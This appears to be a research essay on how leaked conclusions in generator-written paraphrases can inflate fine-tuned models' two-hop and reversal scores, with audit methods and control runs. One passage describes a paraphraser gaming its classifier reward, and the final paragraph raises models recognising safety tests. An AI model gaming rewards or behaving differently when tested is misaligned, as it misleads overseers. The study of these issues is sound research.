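Yang, Kassner and colleagues also removed questions that a model could answer from part of a name, such as which country the University of Washington is in. Naming an invented company Kesh Analytics would create the same problem in every document, because the name suggests what the company does.

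With invented facts, the experimenter has all of the fine-tuning text, so she can check it directly instead of using a substitute. Aliases are harder to find because the generator makes them up, so there is no list of them in advance. It may call Orla Venn "Dr Venn" or "the Tarrow founder". A program can list all the capitalised phrases in the generated text, and sorting that list by hand takes much less time than reading everything.

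Pronouns can hide a leak in a different way. Suppose the generator writes "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs" on one line and "She runs it from Kesh" on the next. If each line is a separate training example, neither contains both "Orla Venn" and "Kesh", so both correctly pass the audit. But if the training software later packs them into one example, the model reads "Kesh" after "Orla Venn", and an audit run before packing will miss the leak. The program should therefore check the examples exactly as the model will see them.

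### Testing what a text implies

An entailment classifier predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For the two-hop test, the experimenter can pair each training text with the held-out inference, "Orla Venn's company is based in Kesh", and flag every text predicted to imply it. This can catch "Dr Venn's company is based in Kesh" even if nobody listed the alias. It may miss "Orla Venn walks to her company from Kesh station", which only suggests where the company is. That sentence still trains the model to produce "Kesh" after "Orla Venn", but the check for shared names would catch it.

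An entailment classifier can't reliably find leaks in reversal experiments. "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs" already implies that the founder of Tarrow Labs is Orla Venn, so the classifier would flag every faithful rewording. If the experimenter instead flags only rewordings that don't mean the same as the premise, the check misses the passive "Tarrow Labs was founded by Orla Venn", which states the fact in the reversed order.

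Sancheti, Srinivasan and Rudinger (2022), in *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation*, ran a classifier in both directions to identify how two sentences were related. It was right for 81.55% of their test pairs. At that accuracy, about 55 of every 300 rewordings would get the wrong label. They also labelled 50 pairs by hand and agreed with the classifier on 78% of them, though with so small a sample the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 87%. Newer classifiers are probably better, but experimenters who use one still need to measure its errors on their own kind of text.

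Sancheti and colleagues also used the classifier to train a paraphraser, rewarding it for sentences with the requested relation to the original. When this was the only reward, the classifier approved 96.75% of the paraphraser's sentences, a higher rate than for the reference paraphrases. Some passed by dropping most of the original's content. Even with added rewards for similarity and variety, the paraphraser learned tricks such as adding "with mexico" to a sentence about girls playing outdoors.

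An experimenter does something similar, though much weaker, if she asks for a new version each time a sentence fails a check. Any remaining leaks are ones the check can't detect. Running the same check again will find nothing, so she needs a different one to confirm the result.

### Using a model as judge

A language model can act as a judge if the experimenter gives it the premises, a training text and a description of every kind of leak. It can look for aliases, hints and reversals at the same time, but it requires one model call per text.

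Yang, Chiang and colleagues reduced this cost by using a similarity search to find the few training texts closest to each test question, then having GPT-4 judge only those. They found rewordings of 12.8% of HumanEval, a programming test, in a set of exercises that GPT-3.5 had generated. They suggest that such contamination can happen unintentionally.

The similarity search is risky with paraphrase augmentation. The texts closest to "Orla Venn's company is based in Kesh" will include hundreds of harmless versions of "Tarrow Labs is based in Kesh", which may crowd the leaks out of the top results. Having the judge read every text is safer.

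The judge's prompt also has to define a leak precisely. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses separate prompts to filter the facts that a model recalled while reasoning. One removes any fact that contains the final answer, and another removes only those that also link it to the question. In the Orla Venn experiment, the broader prompt would delete every rewording of the premise about Kesh. The narrower one should keep those and delete "Orla Venn's company is based in Kesh".

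Both would miss "Orla Venn's company dates from 1998", which gives the model practice in the first step of the inference without containing the answer. An experimenter who wants to exclude such practice has to say so in the prompt.

### Reading by hand

A human reader needs only the text and a list of what to look for. She can catch hints that no program was set up to detect, and her labels are the usual standard for measuring a judge's errors. But she reads one text at a time, so she can miss an answer that can be inferred only by combining several. For example, "Orla Venn's company overlooks the Saltmarket" looks harmless unless she remembers another text that puts the Saltmarket in Kesh.

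Reading all the training text is rarely practical. *REALHOP* (2026) describes a test of multi-hop reasoning in which models write new evidence into existing passages. Automated checks look for missing facts and unwanted changes, and a semantic review looks for problems such as unclear references and unintended correct answers. Two annotators then assess a sample. Such a sample can show how well the other checks work, but it is weak evidence that no leaks remain.

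### How many leaks to expect

Suppose each rewording leaks with probability p, independently of the others. A fact with k rewordings then has at least one leak with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Leak rate per rewording | Facts with a leak, 30 rewordings | Facts with a leak, 300 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% |

If 1% of rewordings leak the answer and each fact has 300 rewordings, nearly every fact has at least one leak, and the average fact has three. To keep the share of affected facts below 5%, the leak rate would have to be under 0.017%, or about one text in 5,800.

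Reading a few hundred texts can't establish a rate that low. Suppose the experimenter reads 300 random texts and finds no leaks. If the true rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. So she can only conclude that the rate is probably below about 1%, which could still mean three leaks per fact. To bring the limit down to 0.017%, she would have to read about 17,500 texts without finding a leak. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) makes the same point about its own tests for leaked outcomes, noting that a null result limits how much leakage there could be but doesn't certify that there is none.

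Three leaked sentences may or may not matter. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed results from models that other researchers had pretrained on data containing a known number of copies of test documents. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21, and 256 copies by about 40. Those documents were a tiny part of a very large training set. Three sentences are a larger share of a small fine-tuning set and could have more effect, but these figures don't show how much.

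### What a judge leaves behind

Suppose a judge has 90% recall, so it finds nine leaks out of ten, and the experimenter deletes everything it flags. A leak rate of 1% then falls to 0.1%. With 300 rewordings per fact, 26% of facts still have at least one leak, the same share as with 30 rewordings and no judge. If 30 varied rewordings are enough to teach the facts, stopping there would reduce the risk as much as writing 300 and filtering them.

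False alarms are less of a problem than missed leaks. Suppose 100 facts have 300 rewordings each, and 300 of the 30,000 texts are leaks. A judge that catches 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless texts will flag 270 leaks and 1,485 harmless texts. Deleting them all removes less than 6% of the training text, which the generator can replace, so it makes sense to write a prompt that errs towards flagging. But the number of flagged texts will then greatly overestimate the number of leaks, since only about 15% of the flagged texts are leaks in this example.

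### When leaks cluster

Leaks probably aren't independent. If the experimenter pasted a fact sheet about Orla Venn into every request about her, dozens of the rewordings about her might contain "Kesh" while those about other people contain no leaks.

If p differs between facts, the share of facts with at least one leak is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k across facts. For a given average leak rate, this share is highest when every fact has the same rate. Suppose the average is still 1%, but all the leaks are in 10 of the 100 facts, where 10% of rewordings leak. Then 10 facts are affected instead of about 95, but each has about 30 leaks.

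When the leaks are clustered in a few facts, the experimenter should drop every fact in which the judge finds a real leak. She loses ten facts but almost certainly removes the problem, because an affected fact would remain only if the judge missed all 30 of its leaks. If she deletes only the flagged sentences, each affected fact keeps about three leaks and has a 96% chance of keeping at least one. When the leaks are evenly spread, dropping every fact with a detected leak would remove about 93 of the 100 facts, so she would do better to correct the generator's prompt and start again.

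She should also spread her reading across facts. If she reads all 300 rewordings of one randomly chosen fact, she has a 90% chance of picking an unaffected fact and finding nothing. If she reads three rewordings of each of the 100 facts, which is the same amount of work, she has about a 96% chance of seeing a leak.

A judge's misses can also cluster in one type of leak. A judge with 90% recall overall might catch every bare conclusion but miss every passive sentence, which could then leak the answers to a reversal test.

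### What published audits have found

Few fact-learning papers from 2025 and 2026 report how many leaks an audit found. Berglund and colleagues also reported no counts for their 2023 manual check. The closest figures come from studies that reworded text for other purposes.

In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (August 2026) audited all 400 rewordings of their test questions. The generator, Qwen3-4B, was given only the question, so it couldn't copy the answer, but it could do part of the reasoning. In one question, a character with five pen pals had stopped writing to two of them, and the generator's version referred to "the remaining 3". Singh and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage" but don't count such cases separately.

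They also compared the numbers in each rewording with those in the original. The numbers differed in 13 of the 400 rewordings (3.25%), but the quantities were equivalent, as when "a decade" became 10 years. The audit covered test questions rather than training text, but in both cases, hiding the test answer from a generator doesn't prevent leaks if its prompt contains enough information to work out the answer.

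The same audit found that the generator had returned the same rewording twice for 138 of the 200 questions. If a fact's 300 rewordings include only 100 different sentences, the fact has 100 chances to leak instead of 300, but any sentence that leaks will appear about three times.

Gisler and colleagues used one judge to check whether paraphrases were faithful. For paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins or eagles, they told a second judge to look for criticism that the generator had softened or reversed. It rejected 1 to 2% of the paraphrases that the first judge had accepted. The researchers read the rejected paraphrases from the generators told to love these animals and found seven softened or reversed sentences about dolphins (0.3% of those accepted) and two about eagles (0.1%). So most of the rejected paraphrases probably did not contain the error that the second judge was told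 to look for.

We can't calculate either judge's recall from these figures, because humans didn't validate the paraphrases that both judges accepted. Even a good judge of faithfulness would accept a passive paraphrase that leaks the answer to a reversal test.

Zhang and Stadie studied whether models that "predict" past events have already seen the outcomes in training. One of their tests needed paraphrases of forecasting questions, so they told a generator to preserve the meaning and conceal the outcome. They then checked that each paraphrase was similar in meaning to the original and that the wording varied, and separately checked that the phrasing didn't hint at the answer. For example, "When will the bill pass?" would be a bad paraphrase of "Will the bill pass?" because it implies that the bill will pass, even though a similarity score might be high.

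An older audit shows how often loosely controlled paraphrasing can go wrong. Sancheti and colleagues paraphrased sentence pairs from an entailment test and labelled the new pairs by rule, without rereading them. When they checked 1,253 by hand, 218 (17%) had the wrong label. A classifier trained on ordinary paraphrases, with labels carried over unchanged, scored 69.7% on those 218 pairs, compared with 83.0% for one trained without paraphrases. The audit measured wrong labels, which are a different problem from leaked answers, and the 17% is mainly of historical interest because today's generators are much better.

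### Planting leaks to measure recall

An experimenter can measure an audit's recall by planting leaks in a copy of the training text. She writes 100 leaking sentences, mixes them into the copy, and records where they are. She runs the audit on the copy without telling the reader or the judge which sentences she added. If the audit finds 90 of the 100, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83 to 94%. The model trains on the original text, so the planted sentences can't affect the experiment.

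The result also lets us estimate how many leaks remain. Suppose the audit finds 90 real leaks among the generator's own sentences. With 90% recall, there were probably about 100, so about 10 remain. Given the uncertainty in the recall, the number remaining could be from 5 to 19.

This works only if the planted leaks resemble the real ones. If all 100 are versions of "Orla Venn's company is based in Kesh", almost any audit will score well. A better set would include passives, joined sentences, aliases and hints, with recall measured separately for each type. The experimenter can have the generator write these by telling it to include the conclusion unobtrusively. Recall estimates from small groups are very uncertain, though. Even if the audit finds all 20 leaks of one type, its true recall for that type could be as low as 86%.

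Comparing two different audits can give a rougher estimate without any planting. Suppose a judge finds 60 leaks and a human reader finds 50, with 40 in common. The reader found 40 of the judge's 60, so her recall is about two thirds, and her 50 leaks suggest a total of about 75. Together they found 70, so about five remain. This assumes that the leaks the judge misses are no harder for the reader to find than the ones it catches. Two language models probably share some blind spots, so using them for the two audits would tend to underestimate the total.

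The experimenter should also run the audit on text known to be clean, such as sentences from templates, to count false alarms. *CleanScore* (2026) reports a similar test of an audit that looks for leaks in a model's answers instead of its training text. In some runs the researchers planted test questions in the fine-tuning data, and in another they followed the same procedure without planting any. The runs with planted questions changed the audit's measurements twelve to twenty-five times as much as the clean run did.

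Zhang and Stadie also varied the number of planted leaks. They trained one copy of a model on documents that revealed the outcomes of forecasting questions, with up to 64 documents per question, and a second copy on the same documents with the outcomes removed. The difference between the two copies was close to zero for questions with no planted documents and rose steadily with the number planted. A test like this shows how large a leak has to be before an audit of the model's answers can detect it.

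### What to publish

Readers can judge an audit only if the paper gives them enough detail to check it. A fact-learning paper that uses a generator should publish:

- the generator's prompt and settings, including any fact sheets or other documents it could see
- the full training text as the model received it, after any splitting or packing, with the source premise of each rewording
- the number of leaks of each type before and after filtering, and how many facts they affected
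- the judge's prompt, its recall for each type of leak, and its rate of false alarms.

Some researchers already do parts of this. Berglund and colleagues printed their generator's prompt, and Singh and colleagues printed both their prompt and their sampling settings. The method in *REALHOP* records the exact text that expresses each fact, which makes it much easier to trace a leak to its source. An experimenter who uses thirty fixed templates instead of a generator can print the list.

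The full training text is the most useful item because other researchers can search it for leaks the original audit didn't cover. For example, anyone with the augmented text from Chaudhry and colleagues could count the test queries it contains for each fact and check whether the model did better on facts with more of them.

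## Control runs that test whether leaks explain the result

To measure how much leaks affect a model's score, the experimenter has to retrain the model on altered text and see how the score changes. An audit can find a leak such as "Orla Venn's company is based in Kesh", but it can't show how much of the score came from that sentence, and it misses leaks that nobody thought to look for.

A flaw in the training text may have little effect. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, studied multiple-choice questions in which the right option was original text and a language model had written the wrong ones. A program using only surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, could tell right options from wrong ones slightly better than chance. Xin trained one model on these questions and another on the same number of questions with every option reworded. The test then put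 one wrong option back into its original wording, to attract a model that judged options by their style. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the model trained on the original questions and by 2.7 points for the other, so there was no sign that the first had learned to use the flaw. But each model had only one short training run, and both scored below the 25% expected from guessing even before that option was changed. Because they had barely learned the task, their results can't show much about which shortcuts they would take.

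### Dropping the affected questions

The easiest control needs no new training. Shi searched the training text for the answers to 213 questions in which the new fact is only an intermediate step toward the answer. The text contained the answers to 31 of them, in phrases such as "University of Paris". Excluding those 31 questions lowered the score of a plainly fine-tuned Qwen2.5 from 30% to 21%.

These percentages imply that the model had answered about 26 of the 31 correctly, whereas 31 random questions would have included about nine correct answers. The original model's accuracy on the same chains with the old facts fell only from 54% to 53%, so the 31 weren't much easier in themselves. Even a score of 30%, which looks like a failure, therefore depended a good deal on words in the training text.

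Comparing with a random removal is generally good practice. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes a formal test of whether dropping contaminated questions lowers accuracy more than dropping the same number at random. But this control covers only the leaks that a search has found.

### Removing one premise

Another control leaves out every document written for one of the two premises. Without the paraphrases of "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs", a model can't infer where her company is based. If it still answers "Kesh" more often than guessing would, it got the answer without combining the two premises.

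Berglund and colleagues removed a premise in Experiment 3 of their chatbot study. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 300 descriptions of each of ten chatbots, with demonstrations for two of them. A second model had the same text without the descriptions of Pangolin, which answers in German. Both models then went through reinforcement learning. The prompts asked in English how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review. The reward for a reply y was

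R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y),

where sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how positive the review is, and is_german(y) is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 if it isn't. An English reply could therefore earn at most 1 and a German one at least 10, but nothing in the prompt mentioned German.

With Pangolin's descriptions in the training text, 88% of the replies were in German after 500 steps, and the average reward reached 9.16. Without them, the model never started replying in German, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. These are averages over 50 runs.

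The German replies therefore depended on Pangolin's descriptions, since the prompt, the other chatbots and reinforcement learning weren't enough to produce them. But the comparison can't show that the model inferred the behaviour from what the descriptions claim. If one of them had quoted Pangolin saying "Es ist sonnig", removing the descriptions would have removed the quotation too, and the German replies would have disappeared whether the model had inferred the behaviour or copied the quotation. Only the manual check for demonstrations is evidence against such a leak. A further run could restore the fact without quoting any German, for example in thirty fixed English sentences saying that Pangolin replies in German. If the German replies returned, that would show the model can produce them without having seen a quotation.

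Reinforcement learning also turns a small tendency into a large one. In the earlier chatbot test, LLaMA-7B answered as Pangolin in German only 9% of the time. When a German reply gets about ten times the reward of an English one, a model that writes one occasionally will soon write them often. So the 88% shows that the descriptions made the German replies discoverable, but not how reliably a model acts on what it has read. Narwhal's replies give a rough idea of that reliability because they earned no reward. The descriptions in this experiment presented Narwhal as Spanish-speaking, and the share of its replies in Spanish rose from 0.01% to 0.15%.

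Premise removal is more informative in a two-hop experiment because there are two sets of documents. A document that leaks the whole answer belongs to one set, so it stays in the training text when the experimenter removes the other. She should therefore do two runs, removing a different premise in each. The score should fall to chance in both runs if the model was inferring, but stay above chance in at least one if it was relying on a leak.

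If the score stays high after the separate rewordings of "Tarrow Labs is based in Kesh" are removed, the control shows that a leak can produce the answer, but not that it did so in the full run. Without those rewordings, a joined sentence such as "Orla Venn's company, Tarrow Labs, is based in Kesh" may teach a direct link from founder to city that it would hardly have taught alongside them. A drop in the score can also mislead, because the model may only have lost practice in producing the word "Kesh". Adding a few sentences like "Kesh has a harbour" would restore that practice without teaching where Tarrow Labs is based.

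### Augmenting only some of the facts

An experimenter with a hundred chains like Orla Venn's can have the generator reword a random half and leave the rest plain. Chaudhry and colleagues had a similar comparison, in which their gain on strict reversals vanished on facts that nobody had augmented. Karmim and colleagues had one too, and their models scored about 1% on people the combined text didn't cover.

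Models learn reworded facts better, so inference and leakage both predict a lower score for the half of the facts left without paraphrases. Rewording those facts with fixed templates makes the comparison fairer. If the model then answers direct questions equally well in both halves, inference predicts similar two-hop scores, while leakage predicts much higher scores for the half reworded by the generator.

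Leaks about some facts can also raise the score on others. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment with 250 questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. The researchers added four reworded versions of each of 125 questions to the fine-tuning data. In all three models they tested, accuracy on the other 125 questions was also higher than with clean fine-tuning. In the Orla Venn experiment, leaked conclusions about fifty founders might similarly teach the model how to handle questions about the rest. The gap between the halves would then understate the effect of the leaks. Training another model on templates alone would reveal this, because no chain in that run has a leak.

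### Separating the generators

The experimenter can also regenerate all the rewordings, sending each premise to a generator in a fresh session that contains nothing about the other premise. The two-hop score should stay about the same if the model was inferring the answer, but drop sharply if it was relying on leaks.

A drop could also mean that the new rewordings taught the premises less well, so the experimenter needs to ask the direct questions again. A stable score doesn't rule out every kind of help. Singh and colleagues found that a generator can do part of the reasoning without seeing the answer. A generator that sees only "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs" can still write "Orla Venn's company is Tarrow Labs", which gives the model practice with the phrase that the two-hop question uses. It can also reverse the names, so using separate generators doesn't protect a reversal test. The control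 run for that test uses only rewordings that keep the names in their original order.

### Adding leaks in known doses

In this control, the experimenter starts from clean text, such as the output of separate generators or templates, and plants one leak per chain, then three, then ten, training a new model each time. If three leaks per chain reproduce the original score, and the audit suggests that the original text had about three, leaks are enough to explain the score. If reproducing the score takes thirty leaks per chain, and the audit suggests that the original text had at most one, inference becomes a much more plausible explanation.

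Known leaks produce effects that grow with the dose. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) measures how much better a model does on original test questions than on reworded ones, then subtracts the same difference for a clean model. The result was −0.012 for models trained only on legitimate data and +0.187 for models trained on the test questions, and results for lower doses fell in between. A higher learning rate raised the result to +0.226, so a control run with planted leaks needs exactly the same training settings as the original run. Results also varied between models, with a standard deviation of 0.146 around the +0.187.

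It also matters which questions the leaks fall on. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) simulates ways of correcting an inflated score. At a high dose of leaks on random questions from the WinoGrande test, the uncorrected score was typically off by 4.6 points, and one of the corrections reduced this to 1.5. When the leaks fell on hard questions, the error was 14.0 points before that correction and 7.9 after it. A generator probably leaks some conclusions much more readily than others, so the experimenter should plant her leaks in the kinds of facts and sentences where the audit found real ones.

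### Training on the flagged texts alone

The reverse approach is to train only on the texts that the audit flagged, adding unrelated text to match the original length. If the model scores nearly as well as before, the flagged texts were sufficient to produce the result. If the model had instead relied on inference, it should now score near chance, provided the flagged texts don't teach both premises. A sentence that joins the premises could teach both, so the experimenter should test the model on the premises here as well.

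A high score may exaggerate the role of the leaks, because they have a stronger effect when no other text about the same people competes with them. A low score doesn't rule out leaks as the explanation for the original result, since the audit may have missed the ones that mattered. Training on everything except the flagged texts is also useful, if she compares that run with one that leaves out the same number of unflagged texts.

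### An invented set of results

The results in this table are invented. They describe 100 chains like Orla Venn's, with 100 companies spread evenly over ten cities, so guessing gives the right city 10% of the time. The first two score columns cover direct questions about the premises.

| Run (invented results) | Founder's company | Company's city | Two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training text | 96% | 97% | 58% |
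| Founder premise removed | 1% | 97% | 54% |
| City premise removed | 95% | 10% | 11% |
| Half the chains from templates, scores for that half | 95% | 96% | 18% |
| Separate generators | 96% | 96% | 17% |
| Separate generators, one planted leak per chain | 96% | 96% | 31% |
| Separate generators, three planted leaks per chain | 96% | 96% | 57% |
| Flagged texts alone | 2% | 12% | 51% |

The full run looks like a success, since the model knows both premises and answers most of the two-hop questions.

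When the founder premise is missing, the model can't name the company Orla Venn started, but it usually names the city that company is in. It can't have inferred the city, so some rewordings of the city premise must leak the answer.

Removing the city premise brings the score down to chance. An experimenter who had done only this run might have taken the drop as evidence of inference, but the documents she removed also contained the leaks.

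The chains from templates score 18%, even though the model knows their premises as well as it knows the others. Using separate generators gives almost the same result, and answers to the direct questions again show that poorer learning doesn't explain the low score.

Planting one leak per chain raises the score to 31%, and planting three raises it to 57%, almost exactly the original figure. If the audit also estimated about three leaks per chain, leaks can account for nearly all of the difference between the original run and the run with separate generators.

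The model trained on the flagged texts learned neither premise but still answers 51% of the two-hop questions correctly, so the flagged texts mostly state the conclusions without the premises.

The 17% score with separate generators is still unexplained. Guessing alone would produce a score that high about 2% of the time, so the model may be doing a little inference, or there may be a leak that nobody has found. If the score had stayed near 58% with separate generators and fallen to 10% in both removal runs, inference would have been the better explanation for the original result.

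Real results are noisier than these. In an online discussion, a reader told Balesni and colleagues that repeating one of their same-document experiments with a different random seed gave about 25% on two-hop questions, compared with about 5% in the paper. Balesni and colleagues replied that the variance was high. An experimenter should therefore repeat each control run several times before interpreting a difference of ten or twenty points.

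### When a model fails for the wrong reason

Clean training text can make a model look less capable than it is, as Balesni and colleagues found when they replaced one of the two invented facts with a real one. They made 17 small datasets, each linking about twenty fictional people to real things. One link, for example, was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these links only, then asked questions such as who created her favourite language. To answer, the model had to recall from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala.

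The fine-tuned models recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. Without written steps, they answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions, whereas models taught two invented facts had stayed at chance. This experiment used no paraphrases, so no generator could have leaked anything. The models went through the plain facts twenty times at a carefully chosen learning rate. Preliminary runs also suggested that paraphrases, learning rate and number of passes didn't explain the difference between the two experiments.

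Part of the 20% is probably guesswork. When Shi ran the same benchmark, Llama 3 answered 8% of its questions correctly before learning any of the invented facts and 17% afterwards. Qwen2.5 improved only from 9% to 11%. Balesni and colleagues also found that Llama's loss was much lower on the right answers than on answers shuffled among the questions. The result is good evidence that Llama can sometimes combine a new fact with an old one, but the ability is weak and may not extend to similar models.

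Shi then changed how the model learned the new facts. An extra term in the loss was

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

where h is the model's internal state at the end of a phrase like "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language", and e is the original model's state when it reads the name "Scala". Minimising this makes the phrase look like the name to the rest of the model. Llama's two-hop accuracy rose from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real thing directly. The training text contained no two-hop questions. The extra term does much of the first step for the model, so this isn't a clean success at inference. But it shows that the second step was available all along, and that the earlier failures came largely from the way ordinary fine-tuning stores a fact.

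Balesni and colleagues had suspected something similar. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to process "Hay" as input. To answer a two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, the model must use the first kind of knowledge to reach the second, and the two may not be compatible. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports this kind of mismatch in trained models. The lower layers correctly represent the bridge entity ("Hay" in this example), but the upper layers have mainly learned to turn it into an output. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* also supports the idea that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer such questions without written steps.

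This doesn't explain why one real fact is enough to help. When a reader asked, Balesni and colleagues replied, "We don't have a good explanation". Another reader suggested that a model has no reason to form a general concept of Hay, who appears in only two facts, whereas Scala appears in thousands of contexts. Balesni and colleagues found this plausible. Six months later, the same reader reported testing the idea with a matching game in which a model learned some of the links between items such as a country, a colour and an animal. A small Pythia model learned 12 of the 30 possible links in a six-item game and could then fill in others, but Gemma 3 1B, trained with low-rank adaptation, could not. These runs are informal and unpublished, but they suggest that the bridge entity may need more connections than a minimal experiment gives it.

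Newer models also do much better on real facts than the failures with invented facts suggest. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three recent models scored between 37% and 64% on two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% on questions with four or more steps.

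An experimenter whose model fails a test built on two invented facts should therefore include a test she expects it to pass. She could teach it that Orla Venn's favourite programming language is Scala and ask who created that language. If the model can recall both facts but fails this test too, the problem may be the training or the prompt, and its failure on "Kesh" is weak evidence about whether it can make inferences.

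### Is clean text too artificial?

Some of the sentences that count as leaks are normal in real text. An encyclopedia would contain both "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs" and "Tarrow Labs was founded by Orla Venn", and a newspaper would print "the Kesh company Tarrow Labs". Berglund and colleagues added paraphrases partly because real training data repeats a fact in many phrasings, and they also suggested varying the order of names. If models learn from text like this, an experiment that removes it may understate what they can do. Balesni and colleagues make a similar point about artificial experiments that differ too much from how leading models learn.

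The objection is right about the richness of the training text, but a test of inference still has to leave the conclusion out of that text. Once the text says that Orla Venn's company is in Kesh, a model can answer correctly without inferring anything, however natural the sentence is. Yang, Kassner and colleagues accepted this requirement even when they tested models on real facts.

The experimenter can make almost everything else realistic. She can give Tarrow Labs products, employees and rivals, mention it at the beginning of some sentences and at the end of others, and state each premise in both orders if she isn't testing reversal. She can also write about other founders and the cities their companies are in, as long as she reports that the training text included that kind of conclusion. She only has to keep out text that connects Orla Venn to Kesh and, if she wants to exclude this too,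 text that trains the model to get from Venn to facts about Venn's company.

For some purposes, even this isn't necessary. If a researcher wants to know whether a deployed model could tell that it is undergoing a safety test, a model that recalls this from a paper is as much a concern as one that infers it. The training data should then be realistic text with every natural leak left in, and the score measures what the model can come to know by any route.
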